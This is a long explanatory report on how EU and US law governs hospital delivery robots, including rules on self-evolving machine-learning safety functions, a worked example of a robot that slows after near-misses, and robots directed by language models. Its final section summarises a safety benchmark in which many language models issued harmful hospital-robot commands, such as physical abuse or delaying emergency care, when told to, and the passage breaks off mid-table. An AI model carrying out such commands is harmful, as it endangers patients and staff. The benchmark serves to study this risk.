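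Under this section, the machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active, so a delivery robot that loses Wi-Fi in a fire doorway might have to stop there. But another requirement is that losing a network connection must not create a hazard. A maker could try to satisfy both by having the robot clear the doorway before it stops, though it is unclear from the text whether this brief movement counts as operating.

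### Protection against corruption

The European Union's new machinery law makes protection against hacking a safety requirement. Software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. TUG's old server, which let outsiders command the robots without an account, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

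The machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and be able to show at all times which safety software it is running. A hospital could therefore find out whether an update had been installed, but not necessarily what it had changed.

The robot must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep the record for five years after the upload. The log is "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority asks for it, so a lawyer for a patient knocked over by the robot could not use this provision to demand it.

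Europe's new Product Liability Directive may help there. It is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The Cyber Resilience Act adds wider security duties for connected products from December 2027.

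### How the AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. A delivery robot that its maker may certify alone does not meet the second condition, no matter how much AI it uses to choose a route.

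In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. Under the earlier rules, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

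| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

A notified body assessing a learned safety function in early 2027 will therefore have to work for up to 18 months without the detailed AI requirements. In the meantime, makers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, where these exist. Where none exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of scientific knowledge. The Commission's guide may not help much yet, because the published chapters are drafts that may still change, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on CE marking.

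Opinions differ on whether this change weakens protection. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the amendment aims to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. That is a fair summary, because the omnibus requires a consistent level of protection but leaves the Commission to work out what this means for a moving machine.

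The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for service efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that decides which ward gets its delivery first clearly serves only efficiency. One that sets the robot's speed at a blind corner may also serve efficiency, but it should count as a safety component because its failure could cause an injury that prolongs a patient's hospital stay.

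The Council of the European Union (2026) circulated an agreed text of further amendments to the Machinery Regulation and five other laws. The amendments would cover digital documents and common specifications. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when suitable harmonised standards are missing, and they could eventually give makers of learning robots another way to show that they comply.

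### When a robot becomes a medical device

In both Europe and the United States, whether a hospital robot is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on where it works.

American law defines a medical device partly as something intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this intent from labels, advertising and the maker's other statements. A delivery robot usually does not meet the definition because it moves medicines without treating anyone. If the maker added a blood pressure cuff, like the one Florence used in Singapore, that function would meet the definition.

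The FDA classes containers intended for transporting specimens as low-risk medical devices. A delivery robot does not become a medical device by carrying such a container, but a maker that sold the robot's own drawer as a specimen container might be selling a medical device.

Whether Europe's Medical Device Regulation applies to a robot also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A medical device that is also a machine may have to meet the Machinery Regulation as well, which is displaced only for risks that more specific EU law covers. For a robot that drives to a bed and takes a patient's temperature, medical device law would cover the accuracy of the reading, while machinery law could still cover driving hazards that medical device law does not address in as much detail.

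An ordinary courier robot falls outside the FDA's remit, so the agency does not review it before sale, and its injury-reporting requirements for makers and hospitals do not apply. The maker also cannot use the FDA's procedure for approving planned software changes in advance, which is for medical devices.

### Robots that move patients on stretchers

Stretcher robots, which move patients on stretchers, are hard to place on either side of this boundary. They navigate much like courier robots but carry a person who may be sedated, injured or attached to a drip. Rovex, an American company, has a pilot with BayCare, a hospital group in Florida, and Shonan Kamakura General Hospital in Japan has tried a stretcher robot.

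American device rules list wheeled stretchers, including some powered ones, as medical devices, so a robot that is itself a stretcher is very likely to be a device. The status of a separate robot that tows an ordinary stretcher is less obvious. The FDA could treat it as a device or as an accessory to one if its maker sells it for moving patients, but it looks much more like a courier if the maker sells it for returning empty stretchers to a storeroom. The same hardware could do both jobs, so a hospital could buy the storeroom version and use it for patients, which would go beyond the maker's intended use.

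Similar questions would arise under European law. Makers generally sell hospital stretchers in Europe as low-risk medical devices, and they can usually certify devices in that class themselves. A robot that carries a patient may therefore fall under medical device law without needing approval from an outside assessor.

That is a weakness, because carrying a patient changes the hazards. A protective stop that is harmless to a box of samples could jolt someone with a spinal injury, and if a robot gets stuck in a lift with a patient on board, someone must reach the patient immediately. The draft revision of ISO 13482 drops the requirements for carrying people, so manufacturers would have to find another suitable standard.

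### What covers a courier in the United States

Workplace law covers some of what device law leaves out. Under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer must keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has no standard specifically for mobile robots and has mostly relied on this duty and on general rules for machinery. If nurses kept reporting that a delivery robot hit people at one corner, the hospital would struggle to argue that it did not recognise the hazard.

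OSHA protects workers but not patients or visitors. If a robot knocked over a nurse and a patient, only the nurse's injury would fall under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Federal OSHA does not cover staff at state and local government hospitals, but many states run their own programs that do.

Product liability covers anyone a defective robot injures, including patients. An injured person can claim that the design was unsafe, that the robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker's warnings were inadequate. They may also sue the hospital for negligence, for example if it ignored earlier near-misses. The threat of lawsuits gives makers a reason to be careful, but a court acts only after someone is hurt. As the Arizona case showed, the injured person may also have to prove what happened using data the company holds.

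Hospital accreditation covers the building and how staff use it. To receive payments from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal conditions on patient safety. Most hospitals show that they meet these conditions through an accreditor such as the Joint Commission. Inspectors can ask how a hospital manages the risks of its equipment, but they do not test how reliably a delivery robot's scanner works.

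Fire rules are one way accreditation affects robots directly. The fire code that Medicare uses limits what hospitals may leave in a corridor. Carts in use are generally acceptable if they leave at least 5 feet (1.52 m) clear and the fire plan covers moving them. In a corridor 8 feet (2.44 m) wide, one parked TUG T3XL leaves 1.87 m. Two parked opposite each other leave 1.30 m, which is too little. An inspector might also question whether a robot that waits ten minutes for a nurse is still "in use".

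No single American body is therefore responsible for all of a delivery robot's safety. A company could lawfully sell one without any federal agency having checked whether it stops for a patient, and the hospital's own assessment may be the only one that considers patients.

### What "self-evolving" means

In Europe, how the law treats a robot whose behaviour changes after sale depends largely on one phrase in Part A of Annex I. Part A covers safety components, and systems built into a machine, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and these always need a notified body.

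The phrase sets three conditions: the behaviour must be at least partly self-evolving, it must use machine learning, and the system must ensure a safety function. The law defines a safety function much as engineers do, but it does not define "self-evolving", as the product testing and certification company Intertek (2025) has pointed out.

The EU law's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, give some guidance. According to recital 55, third-party assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes certain automated functions. Recital 54 justifies assessing systems that can learn or evolve by citing their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

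### A robot that slows down by a fixed formula

Suppose a delivery robot lowers its top speed by a fixed percentage after each near-miss, then gradually returns to normal. A patient may see it behave differently in the same corridor on Monday and Tuesday. But the formula never changes, and anyone with a record of the near-misses could calculate the robot's speed limit.

Part A almost certainly does not cover this robot. An engineer wrote the formula and the robot does not train anything, so it fails the machine-learning test. The slowdown may well be a safety function, particularly if the maker relies on it in the risk assessment, and the robot's behaviour arguably evolves, but neither is enough without machine learning. The robot would probably fall outside the AI Act as well, because that law's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

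Annex III is less clear. It sets extra requirements for control systems whose "behaviour or logic" is at least partly self-evolving and which the maker has designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy". Unlike Part A, this wording does not mention "machine learning". Lawyers usually assume that such differences are deliberate, which suggests that Annex III applies more broadly than Part A. The word "or" also implies that a system can count as self-evolving if its behaviour changes, even if its underlying logic stays the same.

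If a remembered event is enough to make behaviour self-evolving, then a simple restart timer and almost any machine with a counter would also qualify, which the lawmakers probably did not intend. The reference to "varying levels of autonomy" also suggests robots that gain or lose the power to decide things for themselves, and this courier only changes its speed. A court would probably find that the extra requirements do not apply, but a manufacturer could not be sure.

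The uncertainty should matter little in practice, because the extra requirements for such a robot are modest. The robot must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", people must be able to correct it at all times, and it must keep data on its safety decisions for a year. The maker of this courier could meet the last requirement by logging each near-miss and the resulting speed limit.

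Another rule in Annex III applies to every control system, whether or not it is self-evolving. Makers must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery" if they could create a hazard. The rule covers a courier robot that changes its own speed limit. Its maker has to show that every speed the formula can produce is safe, including very low speeds at which the robot might block a doorway, and that the robot does not speed up again too soon.

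So the European Union's machinery law does regulate this robot's memory, but it leaves the maker to check it.

### A model retrained on fleet data

Suppose the maker collects recordings from all its courier robots, trains a new machine-learning model every month and sends it to the robots, much as Diligent does with Moxi. The legal result depends on what the model controls and on who or what changes it.

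| Design | Does it ensure a safety function? | Does Part A require a notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model suggests routes, and a separate scanner stops the robot | Usually not | Usually not |
| Model detects people and triggers the stop, and never changes after sale | Yes | Probably not, though Intertek's reading suggests it does |
| The same model, retrained on fleet data and updated every month | Yes | Probably |
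| The same model, learning on the robot itself | Yes | Yes |

The first row has an exception when the maker's risk assessment relies on the learned model to slow the robot at blind corners, because the model is then ensuring a safety function even though the scanner is separate.

Intertek takes the strictest view of the second row. It argues that training is a form of evolution that then shows in the robot's operation, so most machine-learning components with a safety role would need the stricter treatment. The reasons in recital 54 partly support this, since a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that is still learning. But if every trained model were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Intertek also sells certification services, so it would benefit from a broad reading.

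The third row is the most important for hospitals. A maker could argue that its model does not evolve by itself because engineers change it. That argument is reasonable if people select the data, test each version and decide whether to release it, but weak if new recordings enter training and the updated model reaches the robots automatically. The law covers "partially" self-evolving behaviour, and a system built to change every month from its own experience is hard to describe as "incapable of learning or evolving". A maker that wants certainty should therefore use a notified body in both cases.

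A robot that an outside body assessed before sale may not be assessed again after later updates. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if it was "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires certain new protective measures. Monthly updates are planned, so one that made the robot pass closer to patients might not count.

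Two other rules narrow this gap. The risk assessment has to cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. And if a notified body has examined and approved a type of robot, the maker has to tell that body about changes that may affect compliance and get further approval for them. Neither rule provides a method for predicting the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained yet. The maker could set firm limits, such as a minimum passing distance, and show that no update can breach them.

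The same difficulty exists in the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act does not require a fresh assessment for changes that a provider determined in advance. But the Commission has not addressed whether a system that drifts unpredictably within known bounds is changing in a way its provider "foresaw". *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, finds that robot safety standards also lack a clear way to recertify a machine as it changes. It adds that changes are easier to audit when they happen outside the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The courier with the fixed formula is about as easy to audit as such a robot can be, because its whole history consists of a speed limit and a list of near-misses.

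### The case for lighter rules

A rule requiring a notified body to assess every robot with a memory would discourage useful safety features. The courier robot with the fixed formula never exceeds its original top speed, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. If adding the formula meant months of outside assessment, many makers would leave it out, and their robots would drive at full speed right after nearly hitting someone.

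Delays in reviewing a correction can also be dangerous. If a maker discovered that its model failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, and an outside review of the correction took six weeks, hospitals would have to stop using the robots or run them with a known fault. The cost would burden smaller companies most, and about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union's recitals.

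There is also little point in fully assessing software that cannot override a sound safety layer. If a separate scanner and a fixed speed limit keep people safe whatever the learned model does, an assessor's time is better spent on the scanner and the limit.

### The case for stricter rules

The current list of products that need special procedures covers older dangers, such as portable chainsaws and hand-fed planing machines, but not a robot that hauls heavy loads past people with walking frames. Unlike a trained worker who picks up a chainsaw, a patient with dementia who shares a corridor with a robot has not chosen to be near the machine.

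The Commission can add products to the list, and must consider accidents and serious "close calls" when it does. Member states had to send their first data by 20 July 2025 and must send data again every five years. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes, according to the minutes of its Machinery Expert Group (2025). But hospital records often leave out the robot's part in an injury, so delivery robots could look safer in these data than they are. The law also lets the Commission require outside assessment for a category with a serious potential risk if the methods for assessing new technology are uncertain.

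A rule that covers only "machine learning" also leaves a gap, because a badly chosen fixed formula can hurt people too. For instance, it might count a nurse's deliberate test as a near-miss and slow down a delivery robot carrying urgent medicine. A rule based on how software can affect a safety function would cover both fixed formulas and learned models.

The case for stricter rules is strongest for learned models that decide when to stop, and weakest for the fixed formula. A sensible rule would require outside approval for any update that can weaken a safety function, with a faster process for urgent corrections. Makers could keep assessing simple formulas themselves if they published the highest and lowest speeds each formula allows. The law could require makers to tell the hospital beforehand what will change in updates that affect only routes, because a new route can take the robot past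 a ward that the original risk assessment did not cover.

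## A worked example: a robot that slows down after a near-miss

When a robot slows down according to a fixed formula, European law mostly leaves checking that formula to the robot's maker. This example illustrates what there is to check. The robot and its numbers are imaginary, but researchers have built controllers with a similar kind of memory.

### The rule

The example is a courier robot whose speed cap, the fastest it may drive, is normally 1.0 m/s. Its software counts a near-miss whenever the robot stops for a person and ends up less than 0.3 m from them. The cap then drops to 0.4 m/s and recovers as

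v(t) = 1.0 − 0.6·e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the near-miss and τ, which sets the pace of recovery, is 10 minutes. Each new near-miss starts the formula again from 0.4 m/s.

The table uses the same reaction time (0.3 s) and braking rate (1.0 m/s²) as the earlier stopping examples. The last column adds the distance covered by an adult walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

| Time since near-miss | Speed cap | Stopping distance | Gap needed for an approaching adult |
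|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.40 m/s | 0.20 m | 1.32 m |
| 5 minutes | 0.64 m/s | 0.39 m | 1.89 m |
| 10 minutes | 0.78 m/s | 0.54 m | 2.26 m |
| 20 minutes | 0.92 m/s | 0.70 m | 2.65 m |
| No recent near-miss | 1.00 m/s | 0.80 m | 2.88 m |

If the robot drove continuously at its cap, one near-miss would eventually reduce the distance it travelled by 360 m (0.6 m/s multiplied by 600 s), equivalent to six minutes of driving at full speed.

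### Two identical robots at one corner

Robots A and B are the same model and run the same software. Both go around a blind corner where people come into view 1.5 m away. A patient practising with a walking frame at 0.4 m/s meets each robot in turn at this corner. Suppose each robot starts braking as soon as the patient appears, and the patient keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

B arrives first. It nearly hit a visitor a few seconds earlier, so its speed is still capped at about 0.4 m/s. It stops in 0.7 s, about a metre from the patient. Five minutes later A arrives. It has had no near-miss all day, so it is moving at 1.0 m/s, takes 1.3 s to stop and ends up 0.18 m from the patient.

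Both encounters involved the same corner, patient and hardware. If the patient complained that the robot had nearly hit them, and a nurse who had watched the first encounter disagreed, both would be right. A now has the lower speed cap instead of B. Its encounter counts as a near-miss, so its cap falls to 0.4 m/s, while B's has already recovered to 0.64 m/s.

The memory matters more if a nurse comes round the corner at 1.6 m/s. A would hit the nurse while still moving at about 0.7 m/s, and B would stop with 0.18 m to spare. But about 86 seconds after its near-miss, B's cap rises above 0.48 m/s, the fastest speed at which it can stop in time here, even though the corner is still just as blind.

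### Why a designer would want this

The cause of a near-miss may persist after the event. A trolley may be narrowing the corridor, staff may be running to an emergency, or somebody may have knocked the robot's scanner out of alignment. The software may be unable to tell which, but driving slowly for a while lets the robot stop in less space if the same cause brings another person into its path.

The evidence that trouble clusters in this way is mixed. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that worked for weeks at a time in an elderly-care facility in Vienna and a British office. In 2015 these robots made 1,700 attempts to recover from navigation failures, such as finding no clear path. Another failure followed 993 of those attempts (58%) within a minute or a metre of travel. These failures cluster strongly, but repeated attempts to get past one obstacle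 count separately, and getting stuck is different from nearly hitting someone.

Road accidents cluster much less. Kalair, Connaughton and Alaimo Di Loro (2020), in *A non-parametric Hawkes process model of primary and secondary accidents*, analysed incidents on the M25, London's orbital motorway. In their model, the incident rate is a background rate plus a contribution from each earlier incident, which fades with time and distance. Earlier incidents triggered only 6–7% of the total, and their effect extended over roughly 100 minutes and 1 km. The background rate, which accounted for the rest, varied with rush hours and accident-prone stretches.

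If near-misses in a hospital followed the same pattern, remembering recent ones would help a robot anticipate about one in 15 of them. Location and time of day would be more useful for anticipating the rest. But a hospital ward is very different from a motorway, so a hospital would need to fit such a model to its own robots' records. The fitted model would also give the designer a basis for choosing τ, which is only a guess in this example.

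A robot can also slow down at a corner without remembering anything. *Speed Maps* (2021) describes a test in which a robot's speed limit was 1.5, 0.5 or 0.15 m/s, depending on its location. The robot slowed before a corner with a person standing just behind it. Compared with a robot with a fixed limit of 1.0 m/s, it detected the person earlier, gave them more room and arrived in 28 s instead of 29.1 s. For a corner that is always blind, a permanent limit makes more sense than waiting for a near-miss. Memory is better suited to hazards that no map shows, such as the misaligned scanner.

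### Controllers that remember recent events

The closest published match to the example comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Their controller adjusts how boldly a robot plans after every step, according to how the last step turned out:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here λ is the boldness and ℓ is the loss at that step, a score from 0 to 1 that could be higher when the robot is closer to someone. The designer chooses the target loss ε and the size of each adjustment, η. λ falls when the loss is above ε and rises when it is below, so its current value summarizes every earlier step. The robot in the example recovers just because time passes, whereas λ recovers only through steps with a loss below the target.

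Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average loss over t steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

where λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps. The second term shrinks as the run gets longer. This is a useful guarantee, and it holds however people behave, but it covers the average over a run and not any single encounter. A robot that had to stay 2 m from people on average could pass nine of them at 2.2 m and the tenth at 0.2 m. The proof also assumes that a safe setting exists, which somebody has to establish separately. At a blind corner, a planner that becomes cautious only when a person appears may already be too late.

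They tested the method by simulating a robot among pedestrians from a video recording. With the largest adjustments, it crossed in 16.2 s and came no closer than 1.27 m to anyone. With the smallest, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. A planner that ignored people crossed in 8.6 s but also collided, and the most cautious planner never arrived.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe software that predicts where pedestrians will walk, later compares each prediction with where they went, and widens the robot's safety margins when recent predictions have been poor. In simulations with up to 12 pedestrians and ten runs per setting, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. They also put the system on a four-legged robot but give no collision rate for it.

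The STRANDS robots that Hawes and colleagues describe kept a longer record. They logged whether each attempt to drive a stretch of their route succeeded and how long it took, then preferred stretches likely to be quick and clear at that time of day. This part of the system affected where the robots went but did not set their speed near people.

It is unclear whether any hospital delivery robot in service slows down after a near-miss. MiR lists 11 safety functions for its MiR250, and none depends on earlier near-misses. The closest is the overspeed stop, which holds the robot in place until someone presses the restart button. Diligent has not said whether Moxi's speed depends on earlier near-misses. A hospital could ask its supplier which past events can change the robot's speed, and for how long.

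### When the robot forgets too soon

A restart wipes any memory that the software does not save. If the robot has a near-miss and then gets stuck, a nurse might switch it off and on again. Two minutes after the near-miss, its speed cap should be 0.51 m/s, but the restart has reset it to 1.0 m/s, so the stopping distance is 0.80 m instead of 0.28 m. Staff are most likely to restart a robot soon after something has gone wrong, which is when the memory is most useful.

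Restarts are common enough to matter. The 43 continuous runs of the STRANDS robots lasted 58 hours on average, and one ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The software also relaunched crashed components automatically, which helped the robots keep working for weeks. But if one of those components held the near-miss memory, a crash could erase it while the robot appeared to work normally.

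A restart that cancels the slowdown removes only an extra precaution if the route is safe at 1.0 m/s anyway. But if the maker's risk assessment relies on the slowdown, losing it is a dangerous failure of a safety function.

Saving the near-miss with a timestamp can go wrong too. If the robot's clock is ten minutes slow after a restart, a near-miss from a moment ago appears to be ten minutes in the future. Then t is −10 minutes, and the formula gives a cap of −0.63 m/s. The programmer may not have anticipated a negative cap or decided how the robot should handle it.

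### False alarms and crowds

Repeated false alarms can keep the robot slow all day. Suppose a draught blows a curtain into the robot's path every ten minutes, and the software mistakes it for a person. The speed cap never rises above 0.78 m/s and averages 0.62 m/s, so journeys take about 61% longer. Staff waiting for medicines may ask the maker to switch the feature off, and the robot would then no longer slow down after real near-misses.

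An older method that Lekeufack and colleagues used for comparison had a similar fault. When it mispredicted one pedestrian's path, it widened its safety margins around everyone, even if that pedestrian was far away and not in the robot's path. This often left the robot with nowhere to go. Stopping was not always safe, because pedestrians sometimes collided with the stationary robot.

In the example, each near-miss only restarts the formula, so the cap never falls below 0.4 m/s, even in a crowd. But a designer might reasonably want two near-misses to count for more than one, and subtract a separate 0.6·e^(−t/τ) for each. A second near-miss within about four minutes of the first would then reduce the cap to zero. In a busy lift lobby, the robot would stop where people most need to get past. If the software also counted people who brushed past the stationary robot, it might not move again until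 the crowd had gone.

Guo and colleagues saw something like this in simulation. The older method they tested also widened its margins after prediction errors, and in crowds those margins repeatedly grew without limit. With eight pedestrians coming towards the robot, the older method took an average of 102 s, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav, and most of its runs timed out.

### A warning field set for the wrong speed

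The robot's warning and protective fields have to match its actual speed. Suppose the near-miss software chooses the fields as well as the speed cap. At 0.4 m/s it selects a protective field of 1.32 m, which is enough for an approaching adult, and a warning field of 2 m. If the cap then rises to 1.0 m/s, the robot needs a protective field of 2.88 m. If the fields stay the same, the robot would hit an adult walking towards it while still moving at about 0.8 m/s.

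Correcting only the protective field would extend it to 2.88 m, beyond the 2 m warning field, so the robot would always brake fully without slowing down first.

A gradually rising cap makes such mismatches more likely because robots usually have only a few preset fields. If the fields are sized for 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, and the software picks the nearest one, a robot at 0.78 m/s will use the field for 0.7 m/s, which is about 0.2 m too short. A maker can avoid this by having a separate safety function choose the field from the measured speed, as MiR's robots do.

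### Memory shared across a fleet

If one robot has a near-miss beside a spill, it would help to warn the next robot to slow down there too. In a similar case on the road, two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, in December 2023, according to the company's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Nobody was hurt. A warning from the first car might have prevented the second collision, but Waymo only began sending out corrected software nine days after the collisions.

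But if robots share their near-misses, each one slows down far more often. If 27 robots, the size of UCSF's fleet in 2016, each had a near-miss about every two hours at random times, the fleet would have one about every four and a half minutes. The speed cap would average 0.95 m/s if each robot slowed only for its own near-misses, but 0.58 m/s if every robot slowed for all of them. Most of the robots would then be slowing down for something that happened on another floor.

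Sharing a record of near-misses also spreads mistakes. One robot with a faulty scanner could slow all the others, and so could an intruder who added false near-misses.

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes a household system in which a single assistant is designed to keep a long-term memory of people's preferences, past tasks and place names for several robots. Each robot handles its own navigation and safety-critical control, which is one way to limit the damage from a wrong entry in the shared memory. Such an entry could still send a robot to the wrong room, but it should not change how the robot stops.

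### Staff who can no longer predict the robot

People learn how much room to leave a robot by watching it. In the example, the distance they learn in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. A patient with a walking frame needs about 2.3 s to cross the robot's path. In that time the robot travels 0.9 m at 0.4 m/s but 2.3 m at 1.0 m/s. A patient who learned at the slower speed that a 1 m gap is enough would be relying on the robot to brake in time at the faster speed.

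Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, argue that when a robot adapts its actions to context, people nearby have to cope with uncertainty about what it will do next. The robot therefore needs to give signals they can understand without effort. Nurses might recognise from a coloured light that the robot is in its slow state, but a visitor would not know what the colour meant. The gradual recovery is harder to signal because few people could tell 0.78 m/s from 0.92 m/s by eye. At the higher speed, though, the robot needs 0.39 m more room if an adult is walking towards it.

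The uncertainty also affects fault reports. If a nurse reports that a robot came round a corner too fast, and an engineer finds it driving slowly an hour later, both observations may be accurate even though the software hasn't changed.

### Why testing gets harder

Eder and colleagues point out that traditional certification assumes engineers can examine a system in its final form before anyone uses it and predict the conditions it will meet. A robot that learns new tasks violates the first assumption. The robot in this example satisfies it because its formula never changes, but a tester can still miss much of what the robot does.

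Suppose the tester restarts the robot before each run, sends it towards a dummy and records the result. Every run then begins with no near-miss in memory and a cap of 1.0 m/s, so all 30 runs test the same starting state. If near-misses on a real ward came at random, once every half-hour on average, the cap would be below 0.95 m/s about 56% of the time, and the tests would have covered none of those states.

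The problem grows quickly as the robot remembers more events. Suppose its behaviour depends on the order of the last k events, each of which is one of six types: a near-miss, contact with a person, a sensor fault, a restart, ten quiet minutes, or a staff member releasing the robot after a stop. There are then 6ᵏ possible histories.

| Events remembered (k) | Possible histories | Time to test each for one minute |
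|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 216 | 3.6 hours |
| 5 | 7,776 | 5.4 days |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 115 years |

Each history would also need testing in every relevant scene, such as a blind corner or a crowded lift lobby. The table also omits exact timing, although a near-miss affects the robot in the example more after two minutes than after nine.

The task is far smaller if the past can affect the robot only through four modes, such as normal, cautious, recovering and stopped until released. The next mode then depends only on the current mode and the event that occurs, so four modes and six events give 24 pairs to check. For example, the tester would check that a robot restarted in cautious mode does not come back in normal mode. If all 24 pairs lead to the right mode, any sequence of events will too, because each sequence consists of these single steps.

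This works only if the modes cover everything in the robot's memory. If the designer left out a single yes-or-no value, the number of pairs would double to 48. The tester also has to check how the robot drives in each mode.

Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a controller of this kind with four states: normal, reflex, waiting for recovery, and recovery. When the robot presses too hard on something, it switches to a reflex such as going limp, then waits. A person can start the recovery by nudging it with a force of more than 10 N. They tested the controller on a fixed research arm, so its stopping behaviour is weak evidence of how a courier robot would stop, but the same approach to memory could work on a wheeled robot.

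The speed cap in the example does not fit this scheme as it stands, because it can take any value between 0.4 and 1.0 m/s. Nobody can test every value, so the maker has to rely on bounds or divide the range into steps.

Testing at the speed bounds works well for stopping distance, which always increases with speed. If the robot stops in time at 1.0 m/s with the right fields, it will also stop in time at any lower speed. Testing at the bounds works less well for other faults. Tests at 0.4 and 1.0 m/s would not reveal the mismatched field at 0.78 m/s, and a slow robot can block a doorway that a fast one would clear.

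Alternatively, the designer could round the cap down to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 m/s, which leaves four speeds to test. But v(t) approaches 1.0 without ever reaching it, so after a single near-miss the robot would stay capped at 0.8 m/s until the remaining difference became too small for its computer to represent. In standard double-precision arithmetic, that takes about six hours. The designer therefore also has to decide when a near-miss stops counting, such as after 30 minutes, when v(t) has reached 0.97 m/s.

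## Language models that direct hospital robots

The courier in the previous example keeps very little in memory, and a version with four modes would need only 24 checks. A robot directed by a large language model is much harder to test, because its actions depend on the whole conversation so far. Such a model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can continue a nurse's request with a list of actions for the robot. Nobody has publicly reported a hospital courier in service that works this way, but researchers have tested the idea in simulation and proposed ways to make it safer.

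### From a spoken request to a list of skills

Engineers give the robot a fixed set of skills, such as driving to a named place or picking up an object. They describe these skills to the model in text, along with the rooms, people and objects around the robot. When somebody speaks, separate software transcribes the words, and the model outputs a skill and its details, such as "drive to the pharmacy hatch". The robot's ordinary software carries out the skill and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to select the next skill.

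*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiver in a care home who asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on each resident, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. This request would be hard to enter with buttons on a touchscreen. The language model turns it into a sequence of visits, checks and deliveries, some of which depend on what the robot finds.

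Some newer models turn images and words directly into movements (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, 2026). These models have no list of skills for anyone to check.

### Why the whole conversation matters

Suppose a nurse tells a robot at 9:00 that the patient in bed 3 must not drink before an operation, and at 11:00 a colleague asks it to bring water to everyone in the bay. If the model's input still includes the nurse's instruction, the robot may skip bed 3. If someone has restarted the robot, or the software has dropped the oldest text to make room, it will probably bring that patient water, even though the room, the request and the model are the same.

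The robot's behaviour depends on the conversation so far. If staff used only 100 different sentences, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible ten-sentence conversations. Testing one per second would take about 3 trillion years. Engineers cannot safely group these conversations into a few modes, because a single word may change the robot's next action and nobody knows beforehand which word will do so. Clearing the text after every errand would make testing easier, but the robot would forget what it had been told about bed 3.

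### The health-attendant benchmark

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested how 72 language models respond when someone tells a hospital robot to do something harmful. The simulated room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and several medical devices. The robot, a mobile base with an arm, had 11 skills. Each model received a text description of the room and one instruction, and could either write a command for the robot or refuse.

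The 270 instructions all violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. There were 30 in each of nine categories:

- delaying an emergency response
- discriminating between patients
- physical abuse
- wrong treatment
- breaches of privacy
- damage to the hospital
- obstructing staff
- theft of supplies
- unauthorised changes to medical devices

Even a courier without an arm could do some of these things, such as block a nurse's way to a patient.

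Another language model judged the responses, and the researchers checked 45 of its judgements by hand. On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of cases. The best model did so in 6.3% (17 of 270) and the worst in 98.1%.

| Model family | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 13.5% |
| Gemini | 28.0% |
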